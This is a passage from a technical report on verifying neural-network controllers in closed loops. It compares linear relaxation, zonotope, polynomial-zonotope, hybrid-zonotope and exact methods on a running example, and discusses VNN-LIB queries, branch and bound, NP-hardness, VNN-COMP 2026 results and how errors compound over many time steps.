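The coefficient of x is positive for every permitted α, so the largest value occurs at x = 1 and equals 0.9 − 0.5α. The bound is 0.9 with α = 0, which already proves that [−1, 1] is invariant, and tightens to the exact value of 0.4 with α = 1. By symmetry, the lower bounds are −0.9 and −0.4.

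Backward substitution works better than interval propagation because it keeps each neuron as an expression in x until the last step. The contributions 0.9x, −0.5αx and −0.25x combine into one coefficient before the program finds the worst-case x. Interval propagation takes a worst case at every neuron, so it can use x = 1 at one neuron and x = −1 at another.

The best value of α depends on what the program bounds. For the controller alone, the same lines give u ≤ 0.25 − (0.25 + 0.5α)x, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is 0.5 + 0.5α. The best choice is now α = 0, which gives the exact value 0.5 but the worst bound on the loop. Setting α = 1 makes the loop bound exact but doubles the controller bound to 1. An engineer who tunes α on the controller alone before adding the plant will therefore choose the wrong value for the loop.

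The optimised form, α-CROWN, adjusts the α of each unstable neuron by gradient steps on the final bound. Every intermediate choice of α gives a sound bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

The method also covers the plant equations. Li and colleagues treat the entire loop as one computation graph, a network of elementary operations, and give linear bounds for each kind of operation. For a sine curve, the lines are tangents or chords, depending on which way the curve bends. For a product xy with x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, one lower bound comes from the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative:

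xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

A single backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The whole computation takes longer because the formula for the lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron. The tightest simple method finds them by treating each neuron as an output and running a backward pass from it, so the work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

The main weakness is the gap between the two lines. For an unstable neuron, the region between ReLU and its upper line is a triangle of area −lu/2. The area is 0.5 on [−1, 1] but only 0.05 on [−0.1, 1]. Wide input sets loosen the bounds because they make more neurons unstable and enlarge each triangle.

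A bound can also be exact at its maximum and loose elsewhere. With α = 1, the upper line in the example is 0.15x + 0.25, which meets the true loop at x = 1. At x = 0, it allows a next state of 0.25, although the true next state is zero. This slack does not affect the proof that the box is invariant, but it would prevent a proof that small states shrink. Splitting the input set, which the next section explains, removes this kind of slack.

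### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents the whole output set instead of bounding one quantity at a time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition,

Z = {c + Gβ : every entry of β lies in [−1, 1]},

where c is the centre and the columns of G, called generators, are the directions in which the set extends. An interval is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. Slanted generators describe variables that change together.

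A linear layer maps a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators WG. The range of coordinate i is cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. An unstable ReLU, whose input bounds satisfy l < 0 < u, does not map zonotopes to zonotopes, so the standard method encloses its output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), which adds one generator per unstable neuron.

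In the running example, the input is x = β₁. The two neurons become

h₁ = 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂ and h₂ = −0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₃,

where β₂ and β₃ stand for the unknown errors. Substituting them into the plant equation gives

x⁺ = 0.4β₁ − 0.125β₂ + 0.125β₃,

with range [−0.65, 0.65]. The coefficient of β₁ is the true slope of the loop, and the remaining 0.25 is relaxation error.

The benefit again comes from using the same β₁ for the state and the action. The controller's own zonotope has the range [−0.75, 0.75], which is wider than the interval result. If a program adds the sets without accounting for the shared β₁, it gets [−1.65, 1.65].

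Zonotopes suit loops in which several outputs matter together, such as a position and a speed, because they keep the correlations between these outputs. However, they must be symmetric about their centres, and they gain generators at every unstable neuron. Programs that repeat the calculation over many steps have to merge generators to limit memory use. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) found that allowing ten times as many generators made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but did not delay the step at which it typically became more than 100 times larger than the sampled reachable set.

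Constrained zonotopes add linear equations that the β values must satisfy, so the set no longer has to be symmetric. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) notes that they can represent any convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and no dents. Zhang and Xu use them to describe the full triangle around an unstable ReLU. The triangle includes both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so there is no α to choose. In the running example, the range is exactly [−0.4, 0.4]. But each unstable neuron adds four variables and three equations, and finding a range requires solving a linear program.

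### Polynomial zonotopes and the Chebyshev variant

A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the β values, so it can describe curved sets. If the plant is polynomial, the method introduces no approximation error in the plant update. For example, the cubic loop x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.1x³ maps x = β to 0.4β + 0.1β³, which is already a polynomial zonotope.

Networks still need an approximation. On [−1, 1], ReLU(z) is always within 1/16 of the quadratic z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16. In the running example, both neurons have the same square, because (−x)² = x², and the output weights −0.5 and 0.5 cancel it. This leaves

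x⁺ = 0.4x + e, with |e| ≤ 1/16,

and the enclosure [−0.4625, 0.4625]. The relaxation error is a quarter of the ordinary zonotope's. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) describes such enclosures as tight and fast to compute in practice. The price is a larger set description and a harder final step, because finding the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is a difficult problem in itself. Programs usually bound that range instead.

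Xie and Alanwar study smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. To pass a set through a sigmoid, the program finds an interval that contains the neuron's possible inputs, replaces the sigmoid with a polynomial on that interval, and adds the largest possible error, r, to the output set. Almost all existing tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the interval's centre.

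Taylor polynomials approximate the sigmoid poorly on wide intervals. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs but becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within a distance π of zero. On [−4, 4], the degree-4 polynomial has an error of 0.82, and raising the degree to 8 increases the error to 2.1, more than twice the sigmoid's output range. A Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the function across the entire interval, has errors of 0.031 and 0.0018 at the same degrees. Taylor polynomials do even worse on steeper sigmoids, such as those that switch a controller between modes. These sigmoids become infinite at points closer to the real line, so their Taylor series converge on narrower intervals, and the interval is narrowest for a series centered at the switch.

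The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures can greatly affect the size of the computed output set. For one sigmoid layer with inputs from about −5 to 5, the Taylor enclosure covered roughly 10,000 times the true area, while the Chebyshev enclosure looked identical to the true set. For random layers of 16 tanh neurons (tanh is a rescaled sigmoid), the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one when inputs ranged over ±0.5, 3.1 times as wide at ±2, and 45.7 times as wide at ±6. Through two to four layers, the width ratio settled at about 1.3.

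Gains were much smaller in complete control loops. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest initial set that each method could carry through a run. The methods tied on loops with purely polynomial dynamics, and on the others the Chebyshev sets were 1.02 to 1.67 times as large as the Taylor sets. On two systems, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials turned an "unknown" into a proof, but Xie and Alanwar had chosen initial sets between the two methods' limits. On published benchmark problems with their original initial sets, the two methods agreed to eight significant digits. Improving the Taylor baseline's error bounds also shrank some early gains, reducing closed-loop ratios from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22.

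Chebyshev polynomials therefore help when the activation functions or the plant are smooth but not polynomial, and the set is wide enough that a Taylor expansion approximates them poorly. They have no advantage for a ReLU controller. The two methods performed equally well on a closed loop with a ReLU controller, and the Chebyshev enclosures were slightly wider on separate ReLU layers.

### Exact unions of polytopes

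The exact method of Xiang and colleagues, described in the first section, gives the reachable set as a union of polyhedra. Zhang and Xu build such a union one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input can have either sign, the program splits the set where that input equals zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the neuron's output to zero on the other part, then passes both parts to the next neuron. For a linear plant, the program can add the plant term to each piece while keeping the shared variables, which gives the exact closed-loop set.

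The running example has two neurons, so there are four conceivable patterns, but only two cover more than one point. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is active and the next state lies in [0, 0.4]. For x between −1 and 0, the second is active and the next state lies in [−0.4, 0]. The union of these two intervals is [−0.4, 0.4].

The number of pieces is still the drawback of exact unions, because the safety check needs a linear program for every pair of piece and unsafe region, whereas a single relaxed set needs only one per unsafe region. Exact unions therefore suit small networks and small input sets, for which most neurons are stable.

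### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes store the same union without listing its pieces. They add binary variables, each equal to −1 or 1, to a constrained zonotope, and each combination of their values selects one piece. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) states that a ReLU network maps any hybrid zonotope exactly to another hybrid zonotope.

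Zhang and Xu (2026) report in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that each unstable ReLU adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations. The set's description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons instead of exponentially. However, checking a property of the set, such as whether it meets an unsafe region, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of the binary values. *pyspect* (2025) also warns that practical use requires managing rapid growth in the number of generators, often by enumerating some of the pieces.

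Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of binary variables. Their program ranks the unstable neurons by the triangle area −lu/2, represents those with the largest areas exactly, and replaces the rest with triangles. Raising the limit never enlarges the enclosure, and the result is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons.

The test system was two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, modelled the carts and another controlled them. Together the networks had 12 hidden neurons. The first step involved three unstable ReLUs, and the first four steps together involved nine. Nine binary variables allow up to 512 combinations, which a solver can handle easily. With a limit of two, the program produced larger enclosures that still contained the exact sets. The system is very small, so the test demonstrates the trade-off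 but gives little idea of how the method would perform on a controller with hundreds of unstable neurons.

*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) combines binary variables with polynomial terms in a representation designed for plants that switch between modes and behave nonlinearly within each mode, such as a robot whose foot touches and leaves the ground. For these plants, a hybrid zonotope would lose accuracy on the curved motion, and a polynomial zonotope would split into many sets at the switches. A linear plant with a ReLU controller has no curved motion, so the polynomial terms would be unnecessary.

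### Choosing a method

The following table gives each method's enclosure for the running example and the cost of handling an unstable ReLU.

| Method | Enclosure | Added by each unstable ReLU | How to find a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms | [−1.9, 1.9] | Nothing | Multiply the norms |
| Intervals | [−1.4, 1.4] | Nothing | Read it off |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | [−0.9, 0.9] | A pair of lines | Evaluate at a corner of the input box |
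| Zonotope | [−0.65, 0.65] | 1 generator | Add absolute values |
| Quadratic polynomial zonotope | [−0.4625, 0.4625] | 1 error generator and some quadratic terms | Bound a polynomial |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | [−0.4, 0.4] | A pair of lines | Evaluate at a corner of the input box |
| Constrained zonotope | [−0.4, 0.4] | 4 generators and 3 equations | Solve a linear program |
| Hybrid zonotope | [−0.4, 0.4] | 4 continuous generators, 1 binary generator and 3 equations | Solve a mixed-integer program |
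| Union of polytopes | [−0.4, 0.4] | Up to twice as many pieces | Solve a linear program per piece |

The ranking can change on other networks. Linear relaxation matches the exact methods here only because the network has one hidden layer and the worst case lies at an end of the input interval. In deeper networks, each layer's relaxation lines depend on bounds that are already too wide.

For a large ReLU controller, optimised linear relaxation is usually the sensible first attempt, because it takes little computation and includes the plant. If it fails, an exact representation is practical when only a few neurons are unstable. Zhang and Xu combine the two methods by using CROWN to bound each neuron's input and building the hybrid zonotope from those bounds. The final set is exact even if these bounds are loose, but loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds an unnecessary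 binary variable.

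## Putting the question to a neural network verifier

Comparing an enclosure with a safe set answers a question that computer scientists study under the name neural network verification. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, define the problem for any set X of inputs and any set Y of acceptable outputs: do all outputs for inputs in X lie in Y? For a controller the function is the closed loop g, so the property is

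for all x in X, g(x) is in Y,

and X and Y are the same set if the aim is to prove invariance. A verifier looks for a violation, an x in X for which g(x) lies outside Y. It proves the property by ruling out every such x.

### Writing the query for a box

Most verifiers read two files. One holds the network, usually in a format called ONNX, and the other holds the query, in a language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give this language a formal grammar and meaning, which its first version lacked. A query is a list of assertions, and the verifier has to decide whether any input makes all of them true at once. The user therefore describes the failure, not the goal. For the running example with the safe set [−1, 1], the query looks like this, after a line that states the version:

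```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (< (+ (* 0.9 X[0]) U[0]) -1.0)
            (> (+ (* 0.9 X[0]) U[0]) 1.0)))
```

The assertions that involve only X[0] describe the input set, and the last assertion places the next state outside the safe set. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no input satisfies all the assertions, so [−1, 1] is invariant. The answer "sat" comes with a counterexample. The type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding errors.

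The plant can be written directly in this query because it is linear. VNN-LIB has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so an engineer whose plant contains either function has to build the plant into the network file. The competition benchmark cersyve does this for every plant. Each of its files combines the plant, the controller and the safety conditions, and a verifier can treat them as one network.

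### Why a Euclidean ball is harder

In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the query above is enough. With n state variables and a Euclidean ball of radius r, the input condition is x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ r² and the failure condition is y₁² + … + yₙ² > r², where y is the next state. Both conditions are quadratic. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express them because its grammar lets the user multiply variables, but most verifiers cannot process them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that off-the-shelf tools support only linear constraints.

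One remedy is to replace each ball with a polytope. To keep the proof valid, the input polytope must contain the input ball, and the output polytope must lie inside the output ball. Both replacements make the property harder to prove. In two dimensions, a regular m-sided polygon drawn around the unit circle has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/m) from the centre, and one drawn inside the circle has its sides at distance cos(π/m). Consider a loop that rotates the state and scales it by a factor L. The unit disc is invariant for any L up to 1, but the proof with polygons works for every angle of rotation only if L ≤ cos²(π/m). That limit is 0.5 for squares, 0.85 for octagons and 0.96 for 16 sides. The number of faces needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension n.

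It is often better to compute the squared distance s = y₁² + … + yₙ² as a last step of the network. The failure condition is then s > r², which is linear in s, and the verifier bounds each square between a tangent and a chord. The rewriting by Li and colleagues, described earlier, handles the input ball similarly. Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, replaces polynomial constraints with linear approximations and passes them to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic checks it exactly against the original constraints, within the surrounding region where the network is linear, so the method remains complete despite the approximation.

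### How robustness queries differ

Researchers built much of this software to test image classifiers for adversarial robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the predicted class. In a robustness query, the input ball surrounds one image x₀, and the score of the correct class for x₀ must exceed every other score. A violation is a linear inequality between two scores, so the output condition does not involve a ball.

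The input regions also differ in their number of variables and in how widely each variable ranges. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses images with 3,072 input values, each of which can change by 1/255. The cersyve plants have two to six state variables, but the query covers an entire bounded state space. A verifier can cut a wide region with six variables into smaller boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for images have to divide the problem another way.

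A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, whereas an invariance proof covers the whole region and every later step.

### Search, bound and split

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample first, because that takes the least computation. Projected gradient descent starts from a random input, moves it in the direction that most increases the violation, and brings it back to the edge whenever it leaves the input set. In the running example, the violation is |x⁺| − 1. A search that starts at x = 0.3 climbs to x = 1, where |x⁺| is 0.4, and stops there without finding a counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists.

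The verifier then bounds the output over the whole input set, as in the previous section. If the bounds do not settle the question, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved safe, and splits the others again. In the running example, interval bounds fail on the whole problem but succeed after one split at zero.

| Part | 0.9x | Action u | Next state |
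|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−0.9, 0.9] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.4, 1.4] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.9] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 0.9] |
| [−1, 0] | [−0.9, 0] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.9, 0.5] |

Both halves stay inside [−1, 1], so the unit ball is invariant. On [0, 1] the second neuron is inactive and the action cannot be positive, so the calculation can no longer combine a large positive state with a large positive action. Splitting at 0.5 instead leaves [−1, 0.5], for which the intervals give [−1.15, 0.95]. This extends below −1, so the verifier has to split again.

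The bounds tighten slowly as the parts get narrower. If every part has width δ and one cut falls at zero, the largest upper bound is 0.4 + 0.5δ. Proving that the next state stays within 0.41 of zero therefore takes parts of width 0.02, or 100 parts across [−1, 1]. Cutting six state variables equally finely would give a trillion parts. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The verifier also cuts finely only where coarse bounds fail.

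The alternative for networks with many inputs is to split on a neuron. In one branch, the neuron's input z is at least zero, so ReLU returns z; in the other, z is at most zero, so ReLU returns zero. The neuron needs no relaxation in either branch. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes the condition on z in its bounds using a multiplier β ≥ 0. Let F be the quantity that must stay positive. Where z ≥ 0, F is at least F − βz, so any lower bound on F − βz also holds for F in that branch. The verifier adjusts β to raise the bound.

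Branching matters much more for proofs than for counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 verification competition, runs only the gradient search and the linear bounds, without branching. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the number found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple entered only 17 of the 24 main benchmarks. On cersyve, which it did enter, it found all six counterexamples but none of the six proofs.

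### The mixed-integer encoding

A verifier can also hand the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output h, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore describe ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle from the previous section.

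For the running example, the optimiser maximises 0.9x − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ over x in [−1, 1], with these inequalities for both neurons. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, x lies in [0, 1] and the maximum is 0.4. With a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, x lies in [−1, 0] and the maximum is 0. The other two combinations allow only x = 0. The largest next state is 0.4, and by symmetry the smallest is −0.4. A solver would not need to try the combinations here, because the triangles alone give 0.4. On larger networks, it uses such relaxed problems to rule out many combinations at once, and tight values of l and u help it do this. On smaller networks, where α,β-CROWN calls the optimiser, it first computes l and u by bound propagation.

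This method is complete for a ReLU network with a linear plant and linear constraints, because there are finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons and a linear program gives an exact answer for each. Neuron splitting is complete for the same reason, provided that the verifier solves the linear program when no neurons remain to split. Input splitting with interval bounds is not complete. If the safe output set in the example were exactly [−0.4, 0.4], the property would be true, but the bound 0.4 + 0.5δ would exceed 0.4 for every width δ, and the program would split forever. Similarly, when the plant has curved dynamics, splitting can prove a property that holds with some margin but may never finish if there is no margin.

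### What NP-completeness means here

A complete verifier will eventually return an answer, but there is no useful limit on how long it may take. For ReLU networks with linear constraints, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm can always decide whether one exists in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proofs and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

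The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them the question is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) similarly points out that a solver has to guess the behaviour of the ReLU neurons, not the input values.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) encodes a logical formula as a ReLU network. The formula has m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds. Each true-or-false variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs. The network's largest possible output is exactly (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. A verifier that can decide whether the output reaches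 m/3 can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

Verifying such contrived networks can remain hard even after a little random noise is added to their weights. Soltanalian proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that with noise of standard deviation 1/2,048 on every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network. The result concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian states that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify.

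Froese and colleagues trace the computing time of verification to the number of linear pieces in the network's function. A network with d inputs, up to n neurons per layer and ℓ − 1 hidden layers has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. Checking them one by one is essentially the best possible general method if a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles is true. With one hidden layer of 50 neurons, two inputs give up to about 2,500 pieces and 12 inputs give up to about 2 × 10²⁰. Verification is therefore easier for controllers with few inputs, but depth can cancel this advantage, because the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs if the number of layers can grow.

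NP-completeness means that every complete verifier will probably be too slow on some networks, so "unknown" and "timeout" will remain possible results. A particular controller may still be easy to verify. One competition benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. The formula above allows about 10⁵¹ pieces for an ACAS Xu aircraft network, yet current tools resolve most of the standard queries on these networks in seconds.

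### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for every query. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

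α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 and solved 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726) and NNV (1,150). Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported the same winner in a field of seven tools.

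The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. On a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 queries and Vibecheck solved 53, but one wrong answer left α,β-CROWN with 440 points against Vibecheck's 530. NeuralSAT solved 89% of a set of text-classification queries but scored zero on it because of 86 penalties.

Five benchmarks in the main track are relevant to control.

| Benchmark | Question | Proofs | Counterexamples | Tools that solved every query |
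|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Does the network advise suitably throughout a region? | 139 | 47 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |
| cersyve | Does a learned safety certificate hold in every state? | 6 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT |
| lsnc_relu | Does a drone controller satisfy its Lyapunov conditions? | 68 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |
| linearizenn | Does an aircraft taxiing controller stay close to a linear model? | 59 | 1 | Nine tools |
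| tllverifybench | Does a random network's output stay on one side of a limit? | 20 | 12 | Five tools |

The lsnc_relu benchmark is the closest to this report's subject. It combines a learned controller, a learned Lyapunov function and a small ReLU network trained to imitate a drone's dynamics. Each query covers a ring-shaped region between two level sets of the Lyapunov function. The whole network has only 275 parameters, but only the top two tools proved any queries. By contrast, five tools solved every query in tllverifybench, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Network size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed lsnc_relu, which may have given its tool an advantage, although Vibecheck also solved every query.

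A tool can score well without proving its answers, because the competition rewards correct answers with or without a proof. SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers on sampling and local search, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. It still answered every query in linearizenn and tllverifybench correctly. When a network has few inputs, a thorough search often leads to the right answer.

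The correct answer to a query can be unclear when an output is close to a limit. In an additional cruise control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because a rule accepts counterexamples whose outputs miss the violation by up to 0.0001, without penalising tools that gave the opposite answer.

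### What ACAS Xu shows about checking a network alone

The acasxu benchmark tests the collision-avoidance networks from the first section. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. To check that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the query restricts the inputs to a box describing this situation. The network fails if any input in the box gives the lowest score to "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing.

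The benchmark has 186 queries. Four such questions apply to all 45 networks, and six more apply to one network each. When researchers first ran the queries, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Of the answers, 139 are proofs that cover every combination of inputs in their boxes. The other 47 are counterexamples, specific situations in which a network violates its requirement, so engineers can examine them and retrain the network.

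Proofs of this kind leave out the motion of the aircraft. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the system commands a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes within range, as a designer would want, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved.

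Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They changed the system so that it rounds each state to a grid before running the network, which reduces the network's behaviour to a finite list of cases. For own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof applies only to the system with rounding.

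In the running example, a bound on the network's output can be too weak to prove that the loop is safe. The property "for every x in [−1, 1], the action lies in [−0.5, 0.5]" holds for the controller u = −0.5x, but it also holds for u = 0.5x, which turns the loop into x⁺ = 1.4x and drives the state out of the safe set. To take the plant into account, we can instead ask whether u lies between −1 − 0.9x and 1 − 0.9x for every x in [−1, 1]. These are exactly the actions that keep the next state within [−1, 1], so a "yes" proves that the loop is safe forever, even though the query involves only one evaluation of the network.

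Teuber and colleagues apply this idea to plants in continuous time. They start from a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule keeps the plant safe. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking but permits other accelerations only under certain conditions on distance and speed. The verifier must then show that the network outputs a permitted action in every state the proof covers. They used this method to prove that a vertical aircraft collision-avoidance system is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. For the unsafe scenarios, they obtained a complete list of the regions where the network breaks the rule.

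## Carrying the bounds through many time steps

A one-step proof is enough when the safe set maps into itself. It does not prove a requirement that involves time, such as "reach the landing zone within five seconds". It also fails for a loop whose state leaves the ball for a few steps and then returns, like the two-variable system in the second section. In both cases, a program has to enclose the states at every step up to a chosen horizon.

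### The recursive procedure

Let E₀ be the set of starting states. At each control instant k, the program does the following:

1. It bounds the network over Eₖ, which gives a set of possible actions.
2. It propagates the plant from Eₖ through one control period under those actions, which gives Eₖ₊₁.
3. It compares the result with the requirement and uses Eₖ₊₁ as the next input set.

If every step is sound, Eₖ contains every state the loop can be in after k steps.

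Most plants move continuously while the controller holds its command between two instants, so the program has to enclose the states at all times within the period. These enclosures form a tube around the possible trajectories. The system is safe up to the horizon if no part of the tube meets the unsafe set. It is certain to reach a goal if the whole enclosure at some instant lies inside the goal.

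Some tools avoid computing the tube by replacing the differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) with its Euler approximation x⁺ = x + δ·f(x, u), where δ is the time step. This is simpler, but the proof then applies only to the approximation.

### How enclosure errors compound

In the running example, suppose the program bounds the plant term and the action separately. If the current state interval has radius r, the next has radius 0.9r + 0.5r = 1.4r. Starting from [−1, 1], the radius after ten steps is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. The true radius is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the enclosure is roughly 276,000 times too wide. From the enclosures alone, a reader would conclude that the loop might be unstable.

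The other one-step methods from the third section also multiply the radius by a fixed factor in this example, so their errors compound in the same way.

| One-step method | Factor per step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Layer norms | 1.9 | 613 |
| Separate intervals | 1.4 | 29 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Zonotope | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Quadratic polynomial zonotope | 0.4625 | 0.00045 |
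| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |

How the radius grows over many steps depends mainly on whether the factor is above or below 1. Suppose each step multiplies the radius by m and adds a fixed error e, for example from rounding or a disturbance. If m = 0.9 and e = 0.01, a radius that starts at zero never exceeds e/(1 − m) = 0.1. If m = 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps.

With two or more state variables, errors can grow even when every one-step bound is as tight as its shape allows. For example, suppose a loop turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step. A square of half-width 1 becomes a tilted square whose corners lie on the axes at a distance of 0.9√2, or 1.27. The smallest upright box around it therefore has half-width 1.27, and the next step starts from that larger box. After eight steps the true set is upright again with a half-width of 0.43, but the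 box has a half-width of 6.9. This growth, called the wrapping effect, comes from the corners that each new box adds. In the running example, the growth instead occurs because the bound for each step ignores the action's dependence on the state.

### Keeping the bounds symbolic

Both losses shrink if the program tracks where its uncertainty came from. A zonotope does this within one step by using the same β for the state and the action. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, number each β so that the program can identify the same symbol at any later step. They found that several earlier methods lost this link by chaining a plant analyser to a separate network verifier.

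Symbols also prevent wrapping in the rotating example, because a linear map takes a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. But unstable neurons keep adding symbols, and when the program merges the least important ones to save memory, it loses the dependencies they tracked.

A Taylor model applies the same idea to differential equations. It describes the state at time t as a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that certainly contains the remaining error. For the plant ẋ = −x + u with a control period of 0.1, a second-order expansion in time gives

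x(0.1) = 0.905x₀ + 0.095u + e, with |e| ≤ 0.00025,

for any x₀ in [−1, 1] and any constant u in [−0.5, 0.5]. If the controller computes u = −0.5x₀, substitution gives 0.8575x₀ + e. The polynomial still contains x₀, so the next control period can use the dependence again. For a nonlinear plant, the polynomial can include squares and products of the starting variables, which lets the enclosure bend with the true set.

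These extra terms require a lot of computation. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 35 terms in four variables and 455 in twelve, and the program needs one polynomial per state variable. The error interval also grows from step to step, and wrapping can enlarge it just as it enlarges a box.

The main tools combine these representations differently (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, which preserves the dependence between steps of the analysis that move from one to the other. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear relaxations and the plant with Taylor models, then combines the two symbolically. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. In the 2026 runs for which its developers listed settings, JuliaReach expanded to third or fifth order in time but only to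 first order in the starting state. The low order in the starting state keeps the polynomials small, but it may be one reason JuliaReach often has to split the starting set.

### Unrolling several steps into one network

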